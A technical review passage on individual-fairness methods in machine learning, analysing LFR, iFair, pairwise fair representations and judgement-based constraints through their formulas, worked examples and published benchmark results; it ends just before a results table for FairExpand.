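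The score can even penalize a model for learning a better distance. In the earlier example, a well-informed recruiter hires engineers from the minority and finance graduates from the majority. Suppose the neighbour search ignores group membership, as in *iFair*, and a minority engineer's five nearest neighbours are one minority engineer and four majority engineers. The well-informed recruiter approves only the minority neighbour, which creates a gap of 0.8. A recruiter who ignores group membership and refuses all engineers has no gap and so scores higher, despite choosing the wrong people.

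Averaging can also hide unfair treatment of individuals. If a bank refuses 100 people out of 10,000 while approving all their neighbours, those 100 cases lower the score by only 0.01. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes that Waller and colleagues raised this concern in 2025, along with the score's sensitivity to the metric. They proposed computing the gap for each person separately. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* develops the idea by weighting closer neighbours more heavily instead of counting a fixed number equally. Computing separate gaps makes individual cases visible, but someone still has to choose the distance.

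### The test for hidden group information

Zemel and colleagues also tested whether the representation still revealed a person's group. They trained a linear predictor on the assignment vectors, ŝ = Σ_k p_k(x) u_k, where the u_k are learned weights. The target s is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for others. The score, sAcc, is one minus the average of |s − ŝ|, and they took 0.5 as the score of random guessing. For comparison, they trained a linear predictor on the original attributes without the protected one. On all three datasets, sAcc was much closer to 0.5 with the assignment vectors than with the original attributes.

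Once the groups' average assignments match, however, this test can hardly fail. Let q be the protected group's share of the population. Because the predictor is linear, its average output m is then the same in both groups. If its outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average error is 1 − m in the protected group and m in the other, so

sAcc = q(1 − (1 − m)) + (1 − q)(1 − m) = qm + (1 − q)(1 − m).

This is a straight line in m, running from 1 − q at m = 0 to q at m = 1. The score therefore can't exceed the larger group's share, which is the score from always guessing the larger group. Allowing outputs outside 0 to 1 doesn't raise this limit, because the average error in a group is never smaller than the error of the group's average output.

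About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so the limit there is about 0.68. With ten prototypes, the measured differences of up to 0.0027 per prototype could raise it by less than half a percentage point. In effect, the test measured parity a second time. It could have detected a model whose parity held only on the training data, but not one that encoded group membership in the spread of the assignment vectors. In the earlier example of two groups with the same average vector but different spreads, the best possible sAcc with groups of equal size is 0.5, even though the vectors identify everyone's group.

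### Retests with stronger predictors

In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, some of them from the same team, replaced the prototypes with a neural network. They penalized any difference between the groups' distributions, including differences in spread, rather than only matching averages. They used the same three datasets and the same training and test splits. However, they list gender as the protected attribute for German credit and age for Adult, the reverse of the 2013 paper, which complicates comparisons between the two.

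In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest retest that includes LFR. They compared eight methods on six datasets: Adult, German credit, a bank's marketing records, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose Alaska and Hawaii because flexible models predicted race there much better than linear ones did, so a linear test would miss much of the information about race.

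For each combination of method and dataset, Cerrato and colleagues made 15 random splits into training and test data. They tried 100 settings to find the most accurate model, then retrained it at 11 strengths of the fairness goal, from none to the maximum. Finally, they used an automated machine-learning program to test whether many kinds of predictor could recover the protected attribute from each representation. The study took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 runs of the automated program.

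Four of the eight methods add randomness or round their representations to a few values, and these brought the attacker close to guessing when the fairness goal was strong. For the other four, including LFR, the attacker stayed well above guessing at many or all strengths. Yet all eight performed about equally well when Cerrato and colleagues measured only decision accuracy and the gap between groups. They explain that when the outcome correlates with the protected attribute, a weak classifier looks fair because it predicts both badly. A stronger classifier may detect the group information that remains.

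Cerrato and colleagues tested the AIF360 version of LFR, which returns the same continuous values each time. They read the original paper as describing a random assignment to one prototype. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the parity bound for a vendor that sees only a drawn prototype. One of the four successful methods was a rounded version without randomness, which suggests that limiting the number of possible values can be enough.

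They also offer a theorem to explain the failures. If a network never maps two different records to the same representation, anything that can be inferred from a record can also be inferred from its representation. They assume that a one-to-one activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) guarantees this, but it doesn't. A layer that first adds two attributes gives the same result for the records (1, 2) and (2, 1). Exact collisions may be rare in real data, so the argument is still a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that such networks must fail.

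In LFR, when both groups share the same feature weights, the logarithm of the ratio between two of a person's assignment probabilities is a weighted sum of their attributes plus a constant, because the squared terms in the softmax formula cancel. An assignment vector over K prototypes therefore preserves K − 1 weighted sums exactly. With 21 prototypes, the 20 sums are generally enough to reconstruct a full record of 20 attributes. The parity term equalizes the two groups' average assignment probabilities, but a flexible predictor can still undo the softmax and use the sums.

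Adversarial methods, which train the representation against a predictor of the protected attribute, have a related weakness. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that a classifier trained afterwards could still recover attributes that adversarial training was meant to hide. One reason is that the predictor used during training may be too weak.

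Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, tested whether newer methods could keep the gap between groups below a chosen limit. They did not test LFR. They trained six existing methods and their own, FRG, on 20 random training sets from each of three sources: Adult, Heritage Health and Californian census data. The limits on Adult ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. Several methods that met the limit on validation data often broke it on test data. When the vendor's task was to predict the protected attribute itself, five of the six existing methods failed more often, especially under strict limits.

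The exception was FARE, Jovanović and colleagues' method, which allows only a finite set of representations. It stayed within the limits, although the bounds it could certify were often several times larger than those limits. FRG also kept to the limit in at least 90% of trials. It sets aside a tenth of the training data, trains a separate predictor of the protected attribute, and releases the representation only if a statistical test on the reserved data shows with 90% confidence that the gap is below the limit. The guarantee assumes that this predictor is the best possible one, which training can only approximate.

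*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compared LFR with its own pretrained model, FairTFM, which can produce representations for a new dataset without further training. It evaluated LFR only by the decisions made from its representations. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using 2018 census data from Alabama. With gender as the protected attribute, classifiers trained on FairTFM's representations offered better combinations of accuracy and group fairness than those trained on LFR's.

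Kenfack and colleagues then used XGBoost, a strong predictor that combines many decision trees, to predict the protected attribute from several representations, though not from LFR's. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over gender, race and age, the AUC was 0.783 for the original attributes, 0.746 for a model similar to FairTFM but without a fairness goal, and 0.542 for FairTFM at its strongest setting. At that setting, FairTFM's average accuracy across 120 prediction tasks was 0.688, compared with 0.77 for the best models without a fairness goal. A milder setting reached 0.729.

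## iFair: prototypes without a parity goal

LFR's loss has no term that compares one person with another. In *iFair* (2019), Preethi Lahoti, Krishna Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum kept LFR's prototypes but replaced its parity and prediction terms with one that compares people directly.

Their motivating example is a search for "Brand Strategist" on the German job portal Xing in January 2017. The top ten results contained five men and five women and passed a statistical test of gender parity at every cut-off. Four of the candidates on the full list were:

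| Rank | Gender | Work experience | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | 146 | 57 |
| 5 | Male | 139 | 25 |
| 10 | Female | 220 | 102 |
| 30 | Female | 123 | 56 |

The man at rank 5 and the woman at rank 30 have similar work experience, and her education score is more than twice his. The woman at rank 10 scores higher than the man at rank 1 on both measures. Employers mostly look at the first few names, so a candidate at rank 30 has little chance of an interview, even though the list as a whole satisfies parity.

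### The distance-preserving loss

iFair assigns people to prototypes with the same softmax formula as LFR. A person's representation x̃ is the record rebuilt from the prototypes, so it has the same columns as the original. Let x* be the record without its protected attributes. Lahoti and colleagues call a representation individually fair if, for every pair of people i and j,

|d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x_i*, x_j*)| ≤ ε.

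Two applicants with the same qualifications should therefore have representations within ε of each other, whatever their gender. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, this definition also requires people who differ to stay apart, so giving everyone the same representation normally violates it.

Training minimizes L = λ L_util + μ L_fair, where λ and μ are weights that the data owner chooses and

L_util = Σ_i Σ_n (x_in − x̃_in)²,

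L_fair = Σ_i Σ_j (d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x_i*, x_j*))².

L_util is the same reconstruction error as in LFR. Neither term uses recorded outcomes, so a lender's past decisions can't shape the feature weights through a prediction term the way they can in LFR. The data owner can also use one representation for several tasks.

The distance d is √(Σ_n α_n (x_n − y_n)²), with the same feature weights α_n for everyone. Unlike LFR's distance, it obeys the triangle inequality, because of the square root. The softmax bound derived for LFR therefore holds under the model's own distance, so person x's probability of being assigned to any given prototype is at most e^(2d(x, y)) times person y's.

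This bound doesn't apply to decisions. A vendor that receives the representations can still approve one applicant and refuse another whose numbers are almost identical, if the two fall on either side of a cut-off. Training doesn't enforce a maximum ε either, because L_fair adds up errors over all pairs. Among 2,000 people, each person belongs to only 0.1% of the pairs, so the total can be low even when the errors for a few individuals are large.

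### The solution with all weights at zero

The target distance d(x_i*, x_j*) uses the same weights α that training adjusts. If every weight is zero, all distances are zero before and after the transformation, so L_fair is zero. The softmax then gives each of the K prototypes a probability of 1/K, so everyone gets the same representation. Only the reconstruction loss penalizes this solution, and it drops out when λ = 0, one of the values Lahoti and colleagues tried.

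Suppose two people have one attribute each, with values 0 and 1, and the prototypes are also at 0 and 1. With α = 1, their representations are 0.27 and 0.73. The reconstruction loss is 0.14 and the fairness loss is 0.58, counting the pair in both directions as the formula does. With α = 0, both representations are 0.5, the reconstruction loss is 0.50 and the fairness loss is zero. If λ and μ are both 1, setting α to 0 lowers the total loss from 0.72 to 0.50 and erases the difference between the two people.

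In this tiny case, moving the prototypes out to −0.58 and 1.58 would bring both losses to zero at α = 1. With hundreds of attributes and at most 30 prototypes, the model generally can't preserve everything, and lowering the weights remains an easy way to reduce L_fair. Lowering them becomes more favorable as the dataset grows, because L_fair has a term for every pair of people and L_util only has terms for individuals. With 2,000 people, attributes scaled to unit variance and λ = μ, making everyone identical produces a fortieth of the loss produced by getting every distance wrong by 10% with all weights at 1. Code that averages over people and pairs avoids this imbalance.

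Training can also lower the weight of a single attribute that the prototypes reproduce badly. A small weight may therefore mean that the attribute is hard to compress, not that it is irrelevant to the decision.

FairDiverse, a software toolkit for fair search and recommendation, contains iFair code credited to Lahoti. This code computes the target distances once, before adjusting any weights, so setting the weights to zero should no longer make the fairness loss vanish. However, the target is then an ordinary Euclidean distance over the non-protected columns, so the standard of similarity is fixed by hand and training only learns a representation whose distances approximate it.

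### Classification tests

Lahoti and colleagues tested iFair on five datasets, three for classification and two for ranking. Each category, such as an occupation, becomes its own column, so there are more columns than original attributes.

| Dataset | Records | Columns | Outcome | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,901 | 431 | Reoffending | Race |
| Census (Adult) | 48,842 | 101 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
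| German credit | 1,000 | 67 | Creditworthiness | Age |
| Airbnb | 27,597 | 33 | Rating divided by price | Host's gender |
| Xing | 2,240 | 59 | Qualification score | Gender |

They tried two versions of the model. iFair-a starts training with random feature weights, while iFair-b starts with the weights of the protected attributes near zero. For classification, they trained a logistic regression on each representation and measured its AUC (here for predicting the outcome) and its consistency (the corrected yNN with ten neighbours).

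The next table shows the results when they chose each method's settings for the best harmonic mean of AUC and consistency.

| Input to the classifier | COMPAS: AUC | COMPAS: consistency | Census: AUC | Census: consistency | German credit: AUC | German credit: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| LFR | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
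| iFair-a | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| iFair-b | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

On COMPAS, iFair-b scores 0.01 higher than LFR in both consistency and AUC. On Census, it scores 0.01 higher in consistency but 0.11 lower in AUC. Lahoti and colleagues nonetheless concluded that both versions of iFair had much better individual fairness than LFR, with equal or better utility. The claim about utility is roughly true of accuracy, which was 0.78 for both LFR and iFair-b on Census, although predicting a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate.

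The harmonic mean of AUC and consistency, the paper's own criterion, is also less favourable to iFair-b. On Census it is 0.83 for LFR and 0.77 for iFair-b. The original records score higher than iFair-b on all three datasets, for example 0.73 against 0.70 on COMPAS. By this measure, the consistency that iFair-b adds doesn't make up for the AUC it loses.

When tuned for consistency alone, LFR and both versions of iFair reached a consistency of 0.95 to 1.00, but their AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuning for AUC alone didn't recover the lost information either, as iFair's best AUC on Census was still 0.65. LFR has an advantage here because it learns from the outcome the classifier later predicts.

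The gap between the groups' average predictions was smaller with iFair-b than with LFR on all three datasets (0.15 against 0.26 on Census), although only LFR has a parity term. However, the settings in this comparison were not chosen for parity, so LFR's parity term may have had little weight. Cerrato and colleagues also pointed out that weaker classifiers tend to show smaller gaps.

### Ranking tests

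For ranking, Lahoti and colleagues used 57 job searches on Xing and 43 searches for Airbnb listings. They trained a linear regression to score the candidates and compared the resulting order with the correct one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They also tested FA\*IR, a method that reorders a finished list so that the protected group makes up at least a chosen share of the top results at every cut-off.

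| Method | Xing: tau | Xing: consistency | Airbnb: tau | Airbnb: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| FA\*IR (target share 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| iFair-b | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The tau on Xing is perfect because the "correct" order came from a weighted sum of work experience, education and profile views, which a linear regression can reproduce exactly. A tau of 0.57 means that iFair-b put roughly one in five pairs of candidates in the wrong order, or about 168 of the 780 pairs in a list of 40 people.

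*Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), a survey, reports that iFair had the best individual fairness in these tests but worse utility. But consistency compares the candidates' scores, not their ranks, so it can be high when scores are nearly equal, even though tiny differences between them still decide who comes fifth and who comes thirtieth. A consistency of 1.00 therefore doesn't show that iFair would solve the problem in the brand strategist search.

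Results with different score formulas give reason to suspect that this happened. Lahoti and colleagues varied the weights of work experience, education and profile views in the Xing score and found no significant effect. Yet in the five variants that counted profile views, consistency was always 1.00 and tau was between 0.55 and 0.58. In the two variants without them, consistency was 0.95 or 0.96 and tau was 0.69 or 0.74. A few very popular profiles may have stretched the range so much that everyone else's scores looked alike.

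### Which attributes count

The data owner must still decide which attributes are protected. Every other attribute then counts as a legitimate reason to regard two people as different. Lahoti and colleagues leave this decision to domain experts, laws and policies. They say experts should ideally also consider attributes that correlate strongly with protected ones, such as where a person lives, but that experts usually don't specify these.

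This matters more for iFair than for the Lipschitz condition because iFair is trained to preserve large distances as well as small ones. Suppose two equally qualified applicants live in different parts of a segregated city. The Lipschitz condition allows a lender to treat them alike even if the metric includes their postcodes. iFair's loss penalizes a representation that brings them together, unless the postcode's weight is low. No term in the loss lowers an attribute's weight for being a proxy for race.

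Even a qualification can be a doubtful reason to treat people as dissimilar. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika give an example in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021). In the US case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer excluded applicants of colour by requiring a high school diploma for unskilled work. A diploma is not a protected attribute, so iFair would include it in the target distance unless someone removed it.

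Leaving out protected attributes also has a drawback. iFair's target distance includes field of study but not group membership, so unlike LFR, which weights features separately for each group, it can't treat minority engineers as similar to majority finance graduates.

Choosing how to scale the data is also a decision about similarity. Lahoti and colleagues scaled every column to unit variance, so people with and without a trait that half the population shares differ by 2 on that column. For a trait found in 1% of people, the difference is about 10. With equal feature weights, the rare trait therefore counts as much as ten standard deviations of income. Training can change the weights, but the changes don't reflect anyone's judgment that the rare trait is less important.

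An experiment with artificial data shows how group information can survive in a representation. Lahoti and colleagues generated data for 100 people with two ordinary attributes and one protected attribute, and varied how group membership depended on the ordinary ones. iFair's representations stayed almost the same, while LFR's changed a lot. They regard this stability as a strength, since changing only a person's group has almost no effect on the representation. But in one variant, people belonged to the protected group whenever their first attribute was below 3, so any representation that preserves that attribute also preserves group membership.

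In the first of two replies to concerns about groups, Lahoti and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute. On all five datasets, it did substantially worse with iFair-b's representations than with the original records minus that attribute. But a linear predictor can miss information that a flexible one would find, as the retests of LFR showed. The representations had also lost much of their information about the outcomes, so the protected attribute may be harder to predict partly because they lost detail in general.

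The published formula also leaks protected information, because L_util includes the protected columns and so rewards prototypes that reproduce gender as well as the other attributes. Even if the weight for gender is zero, a person's representation still has a gender column, which contains an estimate based on the other attributes. A data owner should delete that column before passing the records on.

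Their second reply is that anyone who needs parity can add it afterwards. They applied FA\*IR to rankings based on iFair's representations and reported that the combination could reach any required share of protected candidates while keeping iFair's individual fairness. This step requires the candidates' protected attributes, which iFair doesn't need at that stage if it gives those attributes zero weight. Parity can also conflict with consistency. When FA\*IR alone raised the protected group's share of the top ten on Xing from about 33% to 49%, consistency fell from 0.93 to 0.85.

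### Later comparisons

Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2022), in *iFlipper*, compared the methods on Adult at equal levels of consistency, so that their accuracies could be compared directly. iFair was never more accurate than LFR in the six comparisons, which combined three kinds of classifier with two ways of choosing neighbours. For logistic regression at a consistency of 0.94, accuracy was 0.797 for iFair and 0.815 for LFR. Their own method, which changes training labels so that similar people have the same label, reached 0.844, but it had the advantage of receiving the similarity scores used in the evaluation, which neither iFair nor LFR can take as input.

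iFair was also slow. On COMPAS it took more than eight hours on average, compared with 13 minutes for LFR and less than ten seconds for iFlipper. On Adult, Zhang and colleagues had to train it on a sample because the full training set took more than a day. Lahoti and her co-authors reported a similar weakness in accuracy when they tested their next method, in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019): iFair balanced error rates between groups fairly well, but the rates were still fairly high.

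Studies of ranking have found that iFair has little effect on individual fairness. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024), in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, retested iFair and LFR on Xing and on BIOS, a collection of online biographies from 28 occupations. They scored individual fairness by comparing how far apart each pair of candidates was in the original features with the difference in their exposure to employers. The score stayed at 0.85 on Xing and 0.72 on BIOS under both methods. But it also stayed at 0.72 when FA\*IR raised the protected group's share of the top ten on BIOS from 20% to 77%, so it could hardly have detected an improvement.

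iFair's effect on groups was uneven. On BIOS, the underrepresented gender gained places in 17 of the 28 occupations and lost them in seven. On Xing, it gained in 14 of 44 occupations, while the gender that was already overrepresented gained in 20. Rus and colleagues suggest that the remaining features may act as proxies for gender. Treating similar people alike can then mean treating men like other men and women like other women.

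When Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced the *FairDiverse* toolkit, they ran iFair on COMPAS with default settings. Black women made up 10% of the dataset and 10% of the top 100 in the untreated ranking. iFair raised their share of the top 100 to 42%. In-group fairness, which is 1 when a method preserves the order of candidates within each group, fell to 0.55 for the top 100 and 0.30 for the top 300, while the other methods scored at least 0.93. iFair had therefore moved some people ahead of better-scored members of their own group, which is the kind of treatment that individual fairness should prevent. The toolkit's separate score for individual fairness was 0.86 for every method, including no treatment.

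*Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2026) reports the most favourable recent results for iFair, which it used as a baseline. On all three real datasets, iFair raised the most disadvantaged subgroup's share near the top of the ranking with almost no loss of ranking quality, for example from 10% to 15% on COMPAS and from 17% to 22% on a US medical survey. The improvements were unstable on simulated data, where every member of a subgroup suffered the same bias. Rus and colleagues measured only ranking quality and fairness between groups, so their results support using iFair for group fairness, which its loss function does not include.

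## Pairwise judgements in place of a distance

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, by the three researchers behind iFair, moves away from iFair's weighted distance. In their view, that distance reduced the original idea of a metric that society agrees on to a list of feature weights. They argue that people can rarely say how far apart two applicants are, but can often say whether they are equally deserving. For example, an academic recruiter may know that a machine-learning researcher with many citations and a programming-languages researcher with fewer are equally strong, because citation habits differ between the fields. Turning this knowledge into a distance formula is much harder.

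Their method, pairwise fair representations (PFR), needs only such yes-or-no judgements, and only for some of the people in the training data.

### Two graphs and one objective

PFR stores the judgements in a fairness graph, where a link joins two people who deserve the same treatment. The judgements come from arbiters, the people whose views set the standard. If people from different groups are comparable, arbiters can say whether the two people in a sampled pair deserve the same treatment, or sort people into classes whose members are all linked to each other. If the groups are hard to compare, arbiters rank people within each group. The data owner then links people from different groups who fall in the same quantile, such as the top tenth of each group.

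A second graph preserves information from the records. It links each person to their nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, calculated without protected attributes. Each link has weight exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/t), so closer neighbours have larger weights, and the data owner chooses the scale t.

If W^X and W^F are the link weights in the neighbour graph and the fairness graph, PFR looks for representations z that minimize

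(1 − γ) Σ_ij W^X_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖² + γ Σ_ij W^F_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖².

The data owner sets γ between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the judgements more influence. Unlike iFair's loss, this one does not penalise bringing together people whose records are far apart.

PFR assumes that the representation is linear, z = Vᵀx, with fewer numbers than the original record. The problem then becomes

minimize trace(Vᵀ X[(1 − γ)L^X + γL^F]Xᵀ V), subject to VᵀV = I.

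X holds one record per column. Each L is a graph Laplacian, a matrix with each person's total link weight on the diagonal and the negatives of the individual link weights elsewhere. The columns of the best V are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix between Vᵀ and V, which standard software can compute directly. Each eigenvector defines a weighted sum of attributes on which linked people differ little.

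### An example with four applicants

Suppose four people apply to a university. Applicants in group 1 can afford coaching, which adds 2 points to their test scores. Arbiters have ranked the applicants within each group.

| Applicant | Group | Grades | Test score | Rank in own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gita | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hugo | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

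If each person is linked only to their nearest neighbour, the neighbour graph links Eva to Finn and Gita to Hugo. If t = 1, each of these links has a weight of about 0.37. The fairness graph links Eva to Gita and Finn to Hugo, each with a weight of 1.

Suppose PFR reduces each record to one number, z = v₁ × grades + v₂ × test score, with v₁² + v₂² = 1. Neighbours differ by 1 in grades, and people of equal rank differ by 2 in test score. Counting each pair once, the loss is

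0.74(1 − γ)v₁² + 8γv₂².

If γ = 0, only the weight on grades adds to the loss, so the solution uses the test score alone. Eva and Finn get 2 while Gita and Hugo get 0, which separates the two groups completely. If γ = 0.5, the solution uses grades alone, so Eva and Gita get 1 while Finn and Hugo get 0. A later applicant with grades of 1 also gets 1, and nobody has to rank that applicant or know their group. The solution switches from the test score to grades at γ ≈ 0.08.

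The result depends on reducing each person's two numbers to one. If PFR kept two numbers, V would only rotate the data and leave all distances unchanged. The result therefore depends on how many numbers the data owner chooses to keep, as well as on γ.

The constraint VᵀV = I also doesn't guarantee that the representation contains any information. A category such as occupation becomes columns that add up to 1 for everyone. A weighted sum that adds these columns gives everyone the same value and has zero loss, so it is among the best solutions. The data owner has to remove such redundancies first.

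The linear version of PFR implicitly defines a distance, although Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, describe PFR as using judgements without explicitly learning one. The Euclidean distance between two representations is a Mahalanobis distance between the records, with matrix VVᵀ, so linear PFR shares the limits of a single Mahalanobis distance, as in the earlier example of engineers and financiers. Lahoti and colleagues outline a nonlinear version but do not test it.

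### Equal rank as equal merit

Linking people by their rank within their group resembles Roemer's measure of relative effort, which *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) discusses. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) notes that comparing people only with others in similar circumstances avoids having to separate the effects of effort and circumstances on a person's qualifications. However, Roemer ranks people by effort, while PFR can use any ranking, including one by predicted risk.

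The moral assumption is that differences between the groups' overall levels should not count. Lahoti and colleagues call this "anti-subordination" and say that their graph for COMPAS treats people at the same risk quantile as similar, whatever their true risk. If the gap between groups comes entirely from unequal opportunities or biased measurement, linking people this way corrects it. If part of the gap is relevant to the decision, the graph treats people as similar when they differ in a relevant way. In their COMPAS data, 55% of African-American defendants were rearrested, compared with 41% of the others. These figures can't establish which case applies, because arrests also depend on where the police look for crime.

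If a lender gives everyone in a quantile the same chance of approval, both groups have the same overall approval rate, because each quantile contains the same share of each group. Fully enforcing the rank link therefore produces statistical parity, although PFR's loss has no parity term. It doesn't remove bias within a group, so if arbiters underrate women in every racial group, linking the racial groups by rank preserves that bias.

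### Tests of PFR

Lahoti and colleagues tested PFR on three datasets, with race as the protected attribute in each.

| Dataset | Records | Columns | Source of the judgements | Positive outcomes (protected group / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated university admissions | 1,000 | 203 | A program with a separate model for each group | 48% / 51% |
| Crime and Communities | 1,993 | 142 | Residents' ratings of their neighbourhoods | 86% / 35% |
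| COMPAS | 8,803 | 429 | COMPAS risk scores, ranked within each group | 55% / 41% |

Nobody was asked which pairs deserve equal treatment in any of these tests. The judgements for Crime and Communities, which describes places rather than people, were one- to five-star reviews of crime and safety from a website. Lahoti and colleagues warn that residents tend to see their own neighbourhoods favourably. The COMPAS scores come from an undisclosed commercial algorithm.

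The main measure was consistency on the fairness graph, which compares predictions for linked people rather than for nearest neighbours. Like yNN, it gives a perfect score to constant predictions. On the simulated data with all 203 columns, LFR had the highest consistency because it accepted almost everyone, and its AUC was only about 0.55.

PFR had the best AUC on the simulated data, even against the original records, because the simulated judgements agreed with the true outcomes. On Crime and Communities, it was the only method that improved consistency on the fairness graph, but it lost some AUC and some consistency between nearest neighbours. On COMPAS, its AUC and consistency were about the same as those of the other representation methods, although the paper concludes that PFR was consistently best on individual fairness by a substantial margin.

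The other methods received the judgements as extra columns in the training data, but the judgements were not available for the test data. A classifier that learned to rely on those columns would do worse on the test data, so the comparison may favour PFR.

PFR's clearest advantage was in group fairness. On Crime and Communities, Lahoti and colleagues report that both error rates and rates of positive predictions were nearly equal between groups. A useful classifier can't come very close to equalizing both, because the share of violent communities differs so much between the groups. For example, if a classifier labels 70% of violent communities and 30% of peaceful ones in each group as violent, it labels 64% of the protected communities as violent but only 44% of the others.

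A modest number of judgements was often enough. On the simulated data, judgements on 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs gave 90% consistency and an AUC of 95%. On Crime and Communities, consistency rose from 59% with judgements for a tenth of the training data to 68% with judgements for all of it.

### Judgements as constraints on a classifier

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, impose pairwise judgements directly on a classifier. For two people A and B, an arbiter can say that both must get the same outcome, that A must do at least as well as B, that B must do at least as well as A, or that there is no constraint. A symmetric distance can't express the second and third answers, which are one-directional. In the Xing example, an arbiter could require the woman at rank 10 to do at least as well as the man at rank 1, since she scored higher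 on both measures.

The answers don't have to be consistent with one another. Suppose some arbiters say that person j should do at least as well as person i. If h(x) is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, the constraint is

E[h(x_i)] − E[h(x_j)] ≤ γ + α_ij.

γ is the gap that the data owner tolerates for every pair, and α_ij is any excess over it. The average excess, weighted by the share of arbiters who asked for each constraint, must stay below a second limit, η. For example, if i has an 80% chance of approval, j has 50% and γ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2. If half the arbiters asked for the constraint, the pair adds 0.1 to the sum before averaging.

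The algorithm finds the most accurate classifier within these limits by simulating a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the auditor sets a penalty for each constraint, and the learner trains a classifier that minimizes errors plus penalties. The auditor then raises the penalties for constraints that the classifier violates. The final decision rule picks at random from the classifiers trained in all the rounds.

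Jung and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the best possible accuracy while nearly satisfying the constraints. The proof assumes that the learner can solve each round's classification problem exactly, which is hard in general, so they used a heuristic. With their 5,829 COMPAS records, the formula would require about 1.9 million rounds to guarantee an error rate within 0.10 of the best and a slack of 0.11 on each constraint, but in their experiments the algorithm converged within about 1,000.

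### How far people disagree

Jung and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates to each judge 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants. The students saw each defendant's race, age, sex and criminal record, but not whether the person had reoffended. They judged only whether the two should be treated equally and did not use the ordered answers. Their judgements produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 per student.

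Satisfying the constraints reduced accuracy much more for some students than for others. Without constraints, the best classifier had an error rate of 0.32, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. For some students, the classifier could be made much fairer with little loss of accuracy, while for others the trade-off was about as bad as mixing the best classifier with random guesses. The number of constraints explained only part of this variation. With γ at 0.3, its correlation with the error rate was 0.69, and among students who chose about 16 constraints, error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

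When Jung and colleagues combined all the constraints, the classifier could match the best error rate with an average violation of about 25%. They take this to mean that about a quarter of the constraints account for all the difficulty. A classifier that labels 46% of people as likely to reoffend, matching the actual reoffending rate in the data, gives the two people different predictions in about half of randomly chosen pairs, so the students' judgements seem to have agreed partly with the most accurate classifier.

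Jung and colleagues don't report how often students agreed about the same pair, so these results don't measure disagreement directly. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) had ten annotators all judge the same 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for one set and 0.51 for the other, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. At these levels, if the annotators called half the pairs similar, two of them would disagree about nearly one pair in four.

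People can also agree about risk and still disagree about treatment. Wang and colleagues asked 20 people who had served on juries to assess 200 defendants. On average, they would have granted bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 77%.

Later methods require less from the arbiter. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), an auditor reviews a batch of people and the decision policy, and needs to report only one pair treated too differently, if any exists. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) extends this to a panel whose members may disagree. The data owner can later change the panel's threshold to trade fairness against accuracy without consulting the members again. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), each reported violation also specifies which person received the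 higher prediction. These methods still assume that each auditor judges by an implicit distance, although the algorithm never learns it.

### Spreading a few judgements through a network

*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts with even fewer judgements, only 20 or 50 similar pairs in networks with thousands of nodes, such as scientific papers, products or users. A graph neural network computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of connected nodes.

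FairExpand alternates between two steps. It trains the network to classify nodes correctly while keeping known similar pairs close together. A second model then uses the resulting representations to predict which other pairs are similar, and FairExpand adds ten pairs to the list of similar pairs: the model's eight most confident predictions and two random ones. After 15 repetitions, the 150 added pairs far outnumber the original ones.

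In the table below, F1 measures classification quality, with 1 as the best score. Bias is the sum of squared distances between the representations of test nodes, weighted by the nodes' similarity, so lower is better. "Known pairs only" is InFoRM, an earlier method equivalent to FairExpand's first step.

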